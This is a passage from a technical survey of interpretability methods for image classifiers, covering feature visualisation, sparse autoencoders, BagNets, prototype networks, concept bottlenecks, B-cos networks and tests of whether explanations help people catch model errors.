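Even the 80% overstates how well people understood the units. The two new photographs and the reference images all came from the extremes of the unit's range, so a participant could often succeed just by noticing that one photograph resembled the examples. For two ResNets, the researchers made the task slightly harder by choosing photographs from around the 99th percentile of activation instead of the very top, and they made a similar change at the bottom. Accuracy fell sharply with natural references and almost to chance with synthetic ones. People had learned what the most extreme images look like, but little about how the unit responds to less extreme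 ones.

### When the picture does not match the unit

Feature visualisations can fail completely if someone has tampered with the network. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, altered trained networks so that their visualisations showed chosen images, such as the Mona Lisa, while the networks processed photographs almost exactly as before. InceptionV1's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A regulator who relied on such visualisations to inspect a company's network could therefore be deceived.

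Few networks are likely to contain such a trick, so Geirhos and colleagues also examined an unaltered InceptionV1. They visualised the units of its last layer, each of which stands for one class. If a visualisation for "cat" explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. They measured the similarity of these activations on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes.

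The similarity was close to 0 throughout the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. In many of the earlier layers, a synthetic cat resembled a photograph of a cat no more than a photograph of a pizza did. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisations do not explain how the network processes natural images. The experiment supports this for classes in one network and one visualisation method, but it did not test units in the middle layers, which most researchers use the method to study.

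They also proved that knowing a unit's most and least activating images guarantees very little. Suppose a unit's response depends on two pixels with values from 0 to 1:

$$f(x_1,x_2) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2,$$

where both weights are positive and add up to 1. Whatever the weights are, the response is highest when both pixels are bright and lowest when both are dark, so all such units have the same visualisations. But if only the first pixel is bright, the response is $w_1$, which could be anywhere between 0 and 1. The safest guess is 0.5, and it can be wrong by almost 0.5.

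The theorem extends this to neural networks, including trained ones. For any rule that predicts responses from the two extreme images and their activations, there is a network for which the rule does no better than always guessing the midpoint. The rule also cannot reliably predict whether a response is closer to the maximum or the minimum. The guarantee improves if there is a known, low limit on how fast the response can change.

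Like the impossibility theorems for attribution, this result concerns the worst case, and typical units may be more predictable. Participants in the 2021 study did better with synthetic images than with none, but by only seven percentage points, so their results were not much better than the theorem's worst case. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations for exploration and combining them with photographs, although they note that someone can also manipulate a network to make its natural examples misleading.

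### Units that respond to unrelated things

Unlike the units described so far, some units respond to several different things, so no single label can describe them. Researchers call these units polysemantic. Olah and colleagues found one in GoogLeNet that responds to cats' faces, foxes' faces and the bodies of cars.

The most widely accepted explanation for units that respond to more than one thing is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units. For example, suppose cats activate only unit 1, cars activate only unit 2, and foxes activate both. Two units then represent three features, and unit 1 responds to both cats and foxes. A cat and a car together also activate both units, so the network cannot distinguish them from a fox. If cats and cars rarely appear together, the occasional error does less harm than leaving out one of the features.

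*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed this in small artificial networks. When each feature was present in at least about half of the examples, every feature got its own neuron. When features were rarer, the network packed three of them into two neurons with a kind of binary code. At a frequency of 12%, six features shared four neurons in a more complicated arrangement.

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites evidence that polysemantic units can arise not only from a shortage of units but also by accident, from noise or from a training penalty that favours few active units. A larger network would therefore not necessarily have clearer units, which fits the results of the 2023 experiment.

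### Sparse autoencoders

If features correspond to combinations of units, researchers need a way to find the combinations. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on the activations of one layer. For a CNN, its input is the list $a$ of all the units' activations at one position in the image. The autoencoder approximates this list as a sum of learned directions $d_i$:

$$\hat a = b + \sum_i f_i(a)\,d_i ,$$

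where $b$ is a constant and $f_i(a)$ is the strength of feature $i$. There are more directions than units, but only a few should be active at a time. As *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) explains, training therefore minimises the average of

$$\|a-\hat a\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i |f_i(a)| .$$

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises active features. In the example, a fox gives the activations $(1,1)$. The autoencoder could represent them as a cat plus a car, each with strength 1, for a total of 2. If it also has a direction of length 1 halfway between those two, it can represent the fox with a single feature of strength 1.41. This lowers the penalty, so the autoencoder learns a separate feature for the fox.

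*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) applied this method to five early layers. Researchers already knew that one layer had units for curves of various orientations, but that some orientations had no unit. The autoencoder found features for several of these missing orientations. It also split a unit that responds to two very different curves into one feature for each curve and a third that still responded to both. As Gorton increased $\lambda$, the third feature weakened and the other two grew stronger. This suggests that the third feature was an error of the autoencoder, but it also shows that the features depend on a setting the researcher chooses.

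Gorton checked features with photographs from ten levels of activation, not just the highest, which guards against the mistake Zimmermann and colleagues found with their harder task. But the results are selected examples, and Gorton does not claim they show a general trend.

Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, went on to study five later layers. The autoencoders in this study have 16 times as many features as the layer has units. They keep the 32 strongest features at each position and set the rest to zero, so they need no sparsity penalty. In the branches with five-by-five filters, Bozoukov found features for animals facing left or right, for parts of animals and, in later layers, for particular kinds of dog. Many colour features relied heavily on a branch with one-by-one filters, which cannot detect shapes on their own. The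 evidence for these patterns also consists of examples.

Both studies trained mainly on positions with strong activations, because most positions show background and activate the network only weakly. This saves computing time, but the resulting features mostly describe how the network represents objects and reveal little about how it handles a bird's surroundings.

Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, went further and tested whether features affect decisions. Sharma trained an autoencoder on the last feature stage of a ConvNeXt that classifies aircraft, then suppressed selected features and blurred the matching parts of the image to measure the effect on class scores and confidence. Several features corresponded to recognisable aircraft parts and were relevant to the class. Others responded to a mixture of things, and the features located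 parts only roughly.

Another common test is to train a simple classifier on the autoencoder's features. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) applies this test to a CNN for images of patients' nerve cells. High accuracy would show that the features preserve useful information, but not that each one is meaningful.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) shows how large that difference can be. The researchers trained four kinds of autoencoder on artificial data with known features. Three of the four recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, although they explained about 71% of the variance. On real networks, random baselines did about as well as trained autoencoders. The baselines scored 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 when a classifier used a few of the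 features, and 0.73 against 0.72 when the researchers edited features to change the output. The experiments did not involve CNNs, but studies of CNNs use similar tests, so an autoencoder for a CNN should also have to beat a random baseline before anyone treats its features as the network's own.

### Do networks consist of nameable features?

A deeper doubt is whether a true list of features exists. There is good evidence that some units and directions correspond to recognisable things, but that is a much weaker claim than saying that everything a network computes consists of such features and that a long enough list would explain it completely.

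One problem is that concepts have no natural size. "Dog" could be one feature or a hundred breeds, and an autoencoder with enough features could give every training image its own feature. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes separately, using six features. A larger autoencoder might learn nine combinations, such as "red circle" and "blue square". The longer list would hide that the network treats colour and shape independently, even though it would look more detailed.

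A unit's name can also be misleading about its purpose. In the distractor example, the network uses the second unit only to correct its measurement of the plumage, but "leaf detector" would seem a good label because the photographs that most activate the unit would show bright leaves. Its purpose is clear only from how the next layer combines it with the first unit. Other units may detect things that have no short name. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* reports that GoogLeNet has several floppy-ear units, which seem to differ in the length and droop of the ears and in what surrounds them.

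Defenders of the approach can accept all this and still argue that a partial list is useful. The rotation test shows that people aren't just reading names into arbitrary directions, and switching off the units for snow and mountains affected the classification of ski resorts as expected. Engineers checking whether a network relies on a shortcut may need to find only one unit, such as one that responds to the metal token on an X-ray. They can then switch it off and see whether the diagnosis changes, even if they can't name most of the other units.

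This reply is convincing for debugging, but it does not help anyone certify that a network has no other shortcuts. That would require a complete list, and current methods are far from providing one, as the ski resort example shows. Just 20 units account for most of the network's accuracy on that class, but a list of their names would explain its decisions only if people could use the names to predict how the units respond to ordinary photographs.

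## Image models designed to be interpretable

Researchers use attribution maps, feature visualisations and sparse autoencoders to explain networks already trained for accuracy alone. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that this is the wrong approach where mistakes do serious harm, such as in parole hearings and hospitals. She says engineers should instead build models whose structure shows how they reach a decision.

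### Rudin's argument and the reply

Rudin describes an explanation as a second model that approximates the first. If the approximation were perfect, it could replace the original. If it agrees with the original 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and the user can't tell which. Even a close approximation can be misleading. For example, if a model predicts reoffending from age and criminal record, both of which are correlated with race, a second model could reproduce its predictions fairly well from race and so give the false impression that the first one uses race.

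This argument applies to LIME, which fits a simple model to the network, but not in the same way to occlusion. An occlusion result such as "covering the beak with grey lowers the score by 2" can be exactly true without reproducing anything else about the network. Rudin's separate objection to saliency maps is that they show where the relevant pixels are but not what the network does with them. In one of Rudin's examples, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look nearly the same for the same photograph of a dog.

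Rudin also calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate. Most of the evidence comes from tables of meaningful measurements rather than images. When Rudin worked on predicting power failures in New York, the algorithms differed by at most 1%, while interpreting the results and correcting the data brought much larger gains. A more general argument is that many different models usually fit a data set about equally well, so at least one of them is probably interpretable. Caraker and colleagues used the same variety of good models to show that importance rankings are unstable. The general argument makes it plausible that an accurate, interpretable model exists, but it does not provide a way to find one. Rudin concedes that the search can take a lot of computing and expert knowledge, and that image classification has no clear definition of "interpretable".

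Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Discriminative Feature Attributions*, reply that models designed to be interpretable often predict less accurately because their structure limits what they can express. Most also need new training, which is inconvenient for a hospital that already has a working classifier. Rudin proposes requiring anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are, which would help to settle in each case whether interpretability reduces accuracy.

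### BagNets: adding up evidence from small patches

One way to make a CNN easier to follow is to limit how much of the image it can combine. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, replaced many of the three-by-three filters in a ResNet-50 with one-by-one filters, so that each unit in the last convolutional layer covers only a small patch. Their network, BagNet, computes a list $z_p$ of 2,048 features for each patch $p$ and scores class $c$ as

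$$S_c = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P} v_c\cdot z_p ,$$

where $P$ is the number of patches and $v_c$ the weights for the class. Each term in the sum is one patch's evidence. If three patches of a bird photograph give 6 for the beak, 3 for the wing and 0 for the leaves, the score is 3, and the beak accounts for 2 of it whatever the other patches contain. The arrangement of the patches makes no difference. Five separate wheels would give a BagNet more evidence for a bicycle than a photograph of a whole one.

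BagNets are less accurate than an ordinary ResNet-50, but larger patches narrow the gap. The right class was among the top five answers for 80.5% of ImageNet pictures with patches 17 pixels wide and 87.6% with 33 pixels, compared with about 93% for ResNet-50. The modified ResNets that Geirhos and colleagues tested, which had 9-pixel receptive fields and reached 70%, were also BagNets. BagNets are also slower, processing about 155 images per second compared with 570 for ResNet-50, because they shrink their feature maps less.

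BagNets make it easy to see which image patches caused a mistake. One classified a picture of a miniskirt as a book jacket because of some lettering. The patches also show when a model relies on shortcuts. For example, BagNets often recognised the tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, since people tend to photograph the fish while holding it up.

Brendel and Bethge also used BagNet heat maps to choose 100 small patches to mask, then gave the masked images to other networks. The average probability of a ResNet-50's leading class fell to between 0.26 and 0.29. It fell only to 0.49 when they chose the patches using Integrated Gradients on the ResNet-50 itself, and to 0.38 with the best of the four attribution methods. This suggests that ordinary CNNs use much of the same local evidence as BagNets. It also shows that masking tests can give the best scores to maps that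 contain no information about the network under test.

Brendel and Bethge make clear that BagNets are interpretable only in a limited sense. The evidence from different patches adds up in a transparent way, but a deep network still computes the evidence within each patch. An exact contribution can also come from a distractor rather than the signal. The earlier linear model with weights $(1,-1)$ is in effect a BagNet with one-pixel patches. Its contributions of 2.5 and −2 add up to its output, but the −2 comes from an input that contains only the distractor.

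### One object part per filter

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification*, tried to make the filters themselves easier to name. They added a loss for each filter in the top layers that rewards it for responding to one part of one kind of object:

$$\mathrm{Loss}_f = -\sum_{\mu} p(\mu)\sum_x p(x\mid\mu)\,\log\frac{p(x\mid\mu)}{p(x)} .$$

Here $x$ is the filter's feature map and $\mu$ is either a position where the part might be or "absent". The sum is the mutual information between the two, so the loss is low when the feature map reveals where the part is. Training needs no part labels. Each possible position has a template with a single peak, and $p(x\mid\mu)$ is calculated from how well the feature map matches that template. A mask layer then finds the strongest activation and removes everything more than about a quarter of the map's width from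 it.

To test the filters, Zhang and colleagues measured how often a filter's strongest activations overlapped with the same labelled animal part. The average rose from 0.50 to 0.77 for VGG-16 and from 0.35 to 0.65 for AlexNet. VGG-16's accuracy fell from above 98% to about 95 to 97% in telling one kind of animal from random images, but rose from 89.7% to 91.6% in distinguishing six kinds. The modified network also had an extra convolutional layer, which may explain some of the gain.

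Much of the apparent clarity may come from the mask. Zhang and colleagues also measured how much the distance from a filter's peak to landmarks such as the head varied across images. On the six animals, this variation was 0.139 for an ordinary VGG-16, 0.096 for the full method and 0.094 with the mask but no filter loss. The filter loss did make activations more concentrated before masking. But a filter with one peak in a stable place may still respond to more than one concept.

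The method also assumes that each image contains one object and that different classes share no parts. Zhang and colleagues left out ResNets because skip connections mix the patterns of different filters in one feature map. That excludes most modern CNNs. The design is also a poor fit for classes that depend on texture, such as corn or stone walls.

*Embedded Encoder-Decoder in Convolutional Networks Towards Explainable AI* (Tavanaei, 2020) uses the explanation as the classifier's input. A first network turns the picture into a single-channel heat map, and a VGG-16 classifies the heat map without seeing the original. Validation accuracy was 2.8 percentage points lower than for an ordinary VGG-16 on both CIFAR-10 and a small version of ImageNet. An additional layer recovered about two points on CIFAR-10 but made the heat maps worse. The heat map may not show a person everything the classifier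 relies on, because the first network can encode information in any pattern of brightness. For example, it could recognise a bird itself and encode the answer as a faint texture that no person would notice.

### Prototype networks

People often explain a classification by comparison: this head looks like the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, designed ProtoPNet to classify images in this way. Its convolutional layers turn a photograph into a seven-by-seven grid, with a list of features $z$ in each cell. The network compares every cell with stored lists called prototypes, ten for each class, and computes the similarity to prototype $p_j$ as

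$$g_j = \max_z \log\frac{\|z-p_j\|^2+1}{\|z-p_j\|^2+\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant. If $\epsilon$ is 0.0001, a squared distance of 0.01 gives a similarity of 4.6 and a squared distance of 1 gives 0.7. The class score is a weighted sum of these similarities. For one photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow, the similarity was 3.95 to a head of that species and 1.45 to a Brewer's sparrow's head.

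Training has three stages. The first adjusts the filters and prototypes so that each image has a cell close to a prototype of its own class and no cell close to prototypes of other classes. The second replaces each prototype with the nearest cell from a training image of its class, so the network can display it as a real picture. The third adjusts the final weights.

Researchers usually test these networks on CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) lists an accuracy of 79.2% for ProtoPNet with a ResNet-50, and 85.5% for ProtoPool, a later version in which classes can share prototypes. *ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026) lists 84.5% for an ordinary ResNet-50. The comparison is approximate because the training procedures differ.

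ProtoQuant takes an existing network and, without retraining its convolutional layers, groups its features into a list of typical vectors and trains only a new final layer with no negative weights. The table compares it with two other recent designs. PIP-Net treats channels of the feature map as prototypes, and InfoDisent, like ProtoQuant, leaves the original network unchanged.

| Data and network | Ordinary network | PIP-Net | InfoDisent | ProtoQuant |
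|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, ResNet-50 | 84.5% | 82.0% | 83.0% | 82.5% |
| CUB, ConvNeXt-Tiny | 88.4% | 84.3% | 84.1% | 87.6% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 80.9% | – | 67.8% | 77.9% |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-Large | 84.1% | – | 82.8% | 82.9% |

Designing an image model to be interpretable therefore lowers its accuracy, but often only slightly. The loss is larger when the explanation has to be short enough to read. On CUB with ConvNeXt-Tiny, limiting ProtoQuant to ten prototypes per class lowered its accuracy from 87.8% to 67.2%. Fine-tuning raised it to 86.1%, about two points below the ordinary network.

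### Similar to the network, different to a person

A prototype explanation is useful only if the network's similarity scores roughly match what the reader sees as similar. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) showed in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that they may not. In one experiment, they altered correctly classified bird photographs by adding noise too faint for people to see. A ProtoPNet then matched a prototype of a bird's head to the bird's stomach, with a higher similarity score than it had given the real head. It still classified all the altered images correctly.

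That noise was designed to fool the network, but a second experiment used a more ordinary kind. Hoffmann and colleagues compressed the training images of 100 of the 200 species as low-quality JPEG files, as can easily happen when pictures come from different sources. When test images of these species were also compressed, the network found strong similarities to sensible body parts. Without compression, the similarity dropped sharply, although the images looked almost the same to people. The network had learned to use the compression artefacts as a shortcut, which its explanation did not reveal because it showed only pictures of birds.

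The explanations were faithful in that the network did compute its answer from those similarities, but they were misleading because a picture of a head does not show which of its properties produced the similarity. Adversarial training and more varied training images made the networks more robust but somewhat less accurate.

Even the location of a prototype can be uncertain. Each cell in the seven-by-seven grid usually has a receptive field that covers far more of the photograph than the box shown to the user. Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, note that researchers have criticised how ProtoPNet displays prototypes for this kind of imprecision. They instead use a form of relevance propagation, which brings an attribution method, with its usual weaknesses, back into a model that was supposed to make such methods unnecessary.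 They also report that some prototypes show background. Chen and colleagues proposed removing such prototypes after training.

Other measurements test whether each prototype stands for one thing. Purity measures how consistently a prototype matches the same labelled bird part. Janusz and colleagues report a purity on test images of 0.46 for ProtoPNet, 0.36 for ProtoPool and 0.47 for ProtoQuant. PIP-Net reached 0.93, but with a finer grid and retrained convolutional layers. It scored 0.34 with the standard grid and only the last part of the network retrained. *Personalized Interpretability* describes a prototype that matched both a bird's head and its wing, and shows that splitting ten inconsistent prototypes raised their purity from 0.84 to 0.90 without reducing accuracy.

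ProtoQuant is more stable than earlier designs. On a benchmark that makes small changes to each image, its accuracy with a CNN fell from 87.9% to 86.2%, while ProtoPNet's fell from 76.4% to 68.2%. Training moves each of ProtoQuant's prototype vectors towards the average of many patches, although Janusz and colleagues present the prototypes as grounded in the training data. Users see the nearest real patches, which illustrate the prototypes but are not identical to them.

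### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

Prototypes have no names, so the reader must guess what a patch stands for. A concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, first predicts concepts that people have chosen and then predicts the class from those concepts alone. For a bird, the concepts might be "pale wings", "striped tail" and "hooked beak":

$$\hat c = g(x), \qquad \hat y = h(\hat c).$$

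Here $g$ is usually a CNN, $\hat c$ is the list of concept scores and $h$ is a simple classifier, often linear. A person can read the scores and correct a wrong one to see whether the predicted species changes. However, someone has to choose the concepts and label the training images with them. CUB includes such labels, but most image collections do not.

The main criticism is that a concept's score can encode information unrelated to that concept, a problem known as leakage. Suppose two species both have pale wings and no other listed concept separates them. The CNN can give "pale wings" a score of 0.9 for the first species and 0.8 for the second, and the final classifier can separate them with a threshold of 0.85. Someone who reads both scores as meaning that the wings are pale cannot tell why the model predicted different species. The difference between 0.9 and 0.8 might come from the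 beak, the background or the camera.

Training the two stages together encourages leakage, because it rewards any score that helps to predict the species. Training them separately weakens this incentive, but the second stage can still use any extra information the scores contain. In the example, rounding every score to 0 or 1 removes the difference, so the model can no longer separate the two species. Leakage can therefore make a concept model look more accurate than its concepts allow. Restoring the accuracy without leakage would require adding the missing concept.

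The first stage, $g$, is an ordinary CNN. Even without leakage, if pale-winged birds in the training images mostly sit on snow, $g$ may predict "pale wings" from the snow, and the explanation will still contain "pale wings".

### B-cos networks: one linear map per image

B-cos networks take a more mathematical approach. Each unit computes

$$f(x) = |\cos(x,w)|^{B-1}\,\hat w^\top x ,$$

as *Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks* (2025) explains. Here $\hat w$ is the weight vector scaled to length 1, $\cos(x,w)$ measures how closely the input and the weights point in the same direction, and $B$ is a constant. With $B=1$ this is an ordinary linear unit. With $B=2$ and an input of length 1, a perfectly aligned unit still outputs 1, but a unit with a cosine of 0.5 outputs 0.25 instead of 0.5. To produce a large output, the weights have to resemble the input.

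The units have no biases, so for any given image each layer simply multiplies its input by a matrix. Multiplying the matrices of all the layers gives a single matrix for the whole network:

$$f(x) = W(x)\,x .$$

Each pixel contributes its value times its entry in $W(x)$, and the contributions add up exactly to the class score. A ReLU network can be rewritten in a similar way, but *B-cos GNNs* (2026) points out that the resulting weights generally do not align with the input. B-cos maps look like the object instead of static because B-cos weights do align with it.

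*SIC* (2025) argues that these explanations are faithful because they satisfy the axioms that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed for attribution. But this assumes that $W(x)$ is fixed, when it depends on the image. For example, a single unit with $B=2$, weights $(1,0)$ and input $(3,4)$ has a cosine of 0.6, an output of 1.8, and contributions of 1.8 and 0. If the second input dropped to zero, the output would rise to 3. The map correctly describes the multiplication, but it assigns zero contribution to the second input, which helped determine the multiplier.

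B-cos layers favor weights that align with the input, which discourages the filters that best remove a distractor. In the earlier example with the input $(2.5,2)$, the weights $(1,-1)$ cancel the light that falls on both bird and leaf, but they are almost perpendicular to the input, with a cosine of 0.11. A B-cos unit with $B=2$ therefore produces only 11% of the output of a linear unit with the same scaled weights. Its output also varies with the strength of the light, because the light changes the cosine. Discouraging such filters may be part of why the maps are easier to read, though a network with many layers may cancel the light in other ways.

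According to *COMIX* (2025), B-cos networks remain competitive with ordinary networks on ImageNet. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) describes B-cosification, which converts a trained network into a B-cos network by changing its architecture and fine-tuning it. The paper also argues that ordinary trained networks already show meaningful alignment if one computes the backward pass differently. If so, some of the benefit of B-cos networks may be available without a special architecture.

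### Distractor erasure tuning

The remaining methods keep the architecture but change what the network learns, to make it easier to explain. Label-noise gradient descent also changes what the network learns, but does so to prevent memorisation. Bhalla and colleagues propose distractor erasure tuning (DiET), which trains the network so that masking irrelevant pixels no longer disrupts its predictions. They use "distractor" for any part of the image that carries no information about the class, not only structured noise.

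Let $m$ be a mask with a 1 for each pixel to keep and a 0 for each pixel to remove, and let $q$ be a plain colour close to the average of the data set. The masked image is $x_m = m\odot x + (1-m)\odot q$, where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. DiET alternates between two steps. The first looks for the smallest mask that leaves the prediction of the current network $f$ almost unchanged:

$$\min_m\; \|m\|_1 + \lambda_1\,\|f(x)-f(x_m)\|_1 .$$

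The second keeps the masks fixed and adjusts the network so that it gives the same answer with and without the mask, while staying close to the original network $f_0$:

$$\min_f\; \|f(x)-f(x_m)\|_1 + \lambda_2\,\|f_0(x)-f(x)\|_1 .$$

The masks start by keeping the whole image and become smaller in each round.

Bhalla and colleagues tested the method on planted shortcuts. They added a barely visible patch of noise to every chest X-ray without pneumonia, and a ResNet-18 learned to rely on it completely. When they moved the patches to the pneumonia images, the model's accuracy fell from 100% to 0%, so they knew the correct explanation. The table shows the overlap between the highest-ranked pixels and the correct ones, where 1 is perfect. The second data set contained handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds with smaller digits and noise around them.

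| Method | X-rays with a planted patch | Digits |
|---|---|---|
| DiET | 0.82 | 0.46 |
| FullGrad | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Plain gradient | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.00 | 0.30 |

FullGrad is a gradient method that also counts the contributions of the biases. A third test used a set of portraits in which most people with dark hair wore glasses. Nearly all the methods found the glasses, but only DiET also highlighted the hair of blonde people. For grey hair, it highlighted wrinkles and bow ties, which the researchers had not planted. DiET's maps also stayed almost the same when the researchers manipulated the original network so that its gradients pointed to an irrelevant corner of the image.

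The tuned networks gave the same answer as the originals for at least 99.5% of ordinary images. But as Rudin warns, two models can agree on nearly every prediction and still use different features. The X-ray test largely rules out such a difference for the planted patch, but there is no similar check for ordinary photographs. Tuning could also teach the network to infer the class from the shape of the mask, much as retraining can in the ROAR test.

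Bhalla and colleagues prove that masks of this kind recover the correct pixels, but only for the best possible classifier and a signal without redundancy. If a bird's head and tail are each enough to identify it, the smallest mask keeps only one of them. Their definition also requires the kept pixels to predict the class as well as the whole image does. The mask would therefore have to keep a leaf that helps the network correct for the light, so DiET counts suppressors as signal, although Haufe and colleagues do not. Bhalla and colleagues acknowledge that DiET identifies which pixels matter but not how they affect the answer. It also needs the full training data.

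### Adversarial training

Adversarial training makes a network's gradient maps cleaner, and its objective suggests why. For each training image it looks for the small change that does the most damage, and trains the network on the changed image:

$$\min_w \;\text{average of}\; \max_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon} \mathcal L(x+\delta) .$$

If every pixel may change by at most $\varepsilon$, the loss can rise by roughly $\varepsilon\sum_i|\partial\mathcal L/\partial x_i|$. Training against such changes therefore penalises large gradients except where they improve the classification.

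In the earlier example, the score depends on 100 plumage pixels with weights of 0.05 and 1,000 leaf pixels with weights of ±0.01. An attacker who may change every pixel by 0.1 can lower the score by 0.5 through the plumage and by 1 through the leaves. Dropping the leaf weights removes two thirds of this damage and loses no useful information, because the leaves add only noise to the score. It also removes the specks on the leaves from the saliency map.

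On this explanation, the network discards only noise. A second explanation, based on the non-robust features of Ilyas and colleagues, is that it also discards real signal that is fragile and looks like noise to people. This would explain the small loss of accuracy that usually comes with adversarial training, which Nielsen, Grundeland and colleagues mention in *Targeted Background Removal Creates Interpretable Feature Visualizations* (2023). The two explanations are compatible, and a cleaner map alone is not enough to distinguish them.

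Neither implies that the network relies mainly on the object. In tests by Moayeri and colleagues, adversarially trained ResNets had the lowest relative foreground sensitivity. Adversarial training favours features that are hard to disturb, such as a large, uniform background.

### Removing backgrounds from the training images

A more direct way to make a network use the object is to train it on pictures that show only the object. Nielsen and colleagues used PASCAL VOC 2012, an image collection with 20 classes and hand-outlined objects. They trained four ResNet-18 networks and tested them all on pictures with normal backgrounds.

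| Training images | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unmodified | 94.8% |
| Half unmodified, half with a black background | 88.8% |
| Black background | 83.6% |
| Random noise as background | 79.0% |

Images generated to maximise the class scores were mostly static for the ordinary network. The network trained on black backgrounds produced recognisable ears and eyes for "cat", and an orange pot with green leaves for "potted plant". The network trained on the mixed set produced similar pictures that included some of the surroundings. Training on noise backgrounds helped much less. All these judgements were made by eye.

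The training that Nielsen and colleagues credit with also improving accuracy did so only on the training images. On new images, accuracy fell by 6 to 16 points. Part of the loss may come from removing backgrounds that help identify the object. Another part probably comes from the unfamiliar test images, since a network that has seen only black backgrounds has had no chance to learn to ignore leaves or other clutter. Pasting objects onto backgrounds from random classes, as Xiao and colleagues did, provides that clutter without making it informative.

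### Do the explanations help people catch mistakes?

A model's explanation should let a doctor tell when the model is wrong. This is a harder test than whether people like the explanation or find it convincing. Bhalla and colleagues cite research showing that people tend to trust explanations whether or not they are correct, especially explanations that look appealing or confirm what they already believe.

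Prototype explanations may be particularly likely to make a wrong prediction look convincing. A network that mistakes one sparrow for another can still show a real photograph of a sparrow's head that looks like the one in the picture. Schlinge and colleagues report that confirmation bias and differences in how people understand explanations make it hard for users to guess what a model will predict. They conclude that the models are not yet reliable enough to support people's decisions. They also mention HIVE, a framework for testing explanations on people, and a breast cancer diagnosis study in which users accepted visual explanations. Someone who accepts every explanation will not catch any errors, so acceptance is not evidence that the explanations work.

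A fair test would show one group of people correct and incorrect predictions with explanations, show another group only the predictions, and compare the two groups' judgements. It should include mistakes between similar species as well as obvious ones. People would easily notice the error when a BagNet classified a miniskirt as a book jacket, since they can see that the lettering is on a skirt. It would be much harder to notice that a ProtoPNet relied on JPEG compression, because its explanation pointed to the right part of the right bird.
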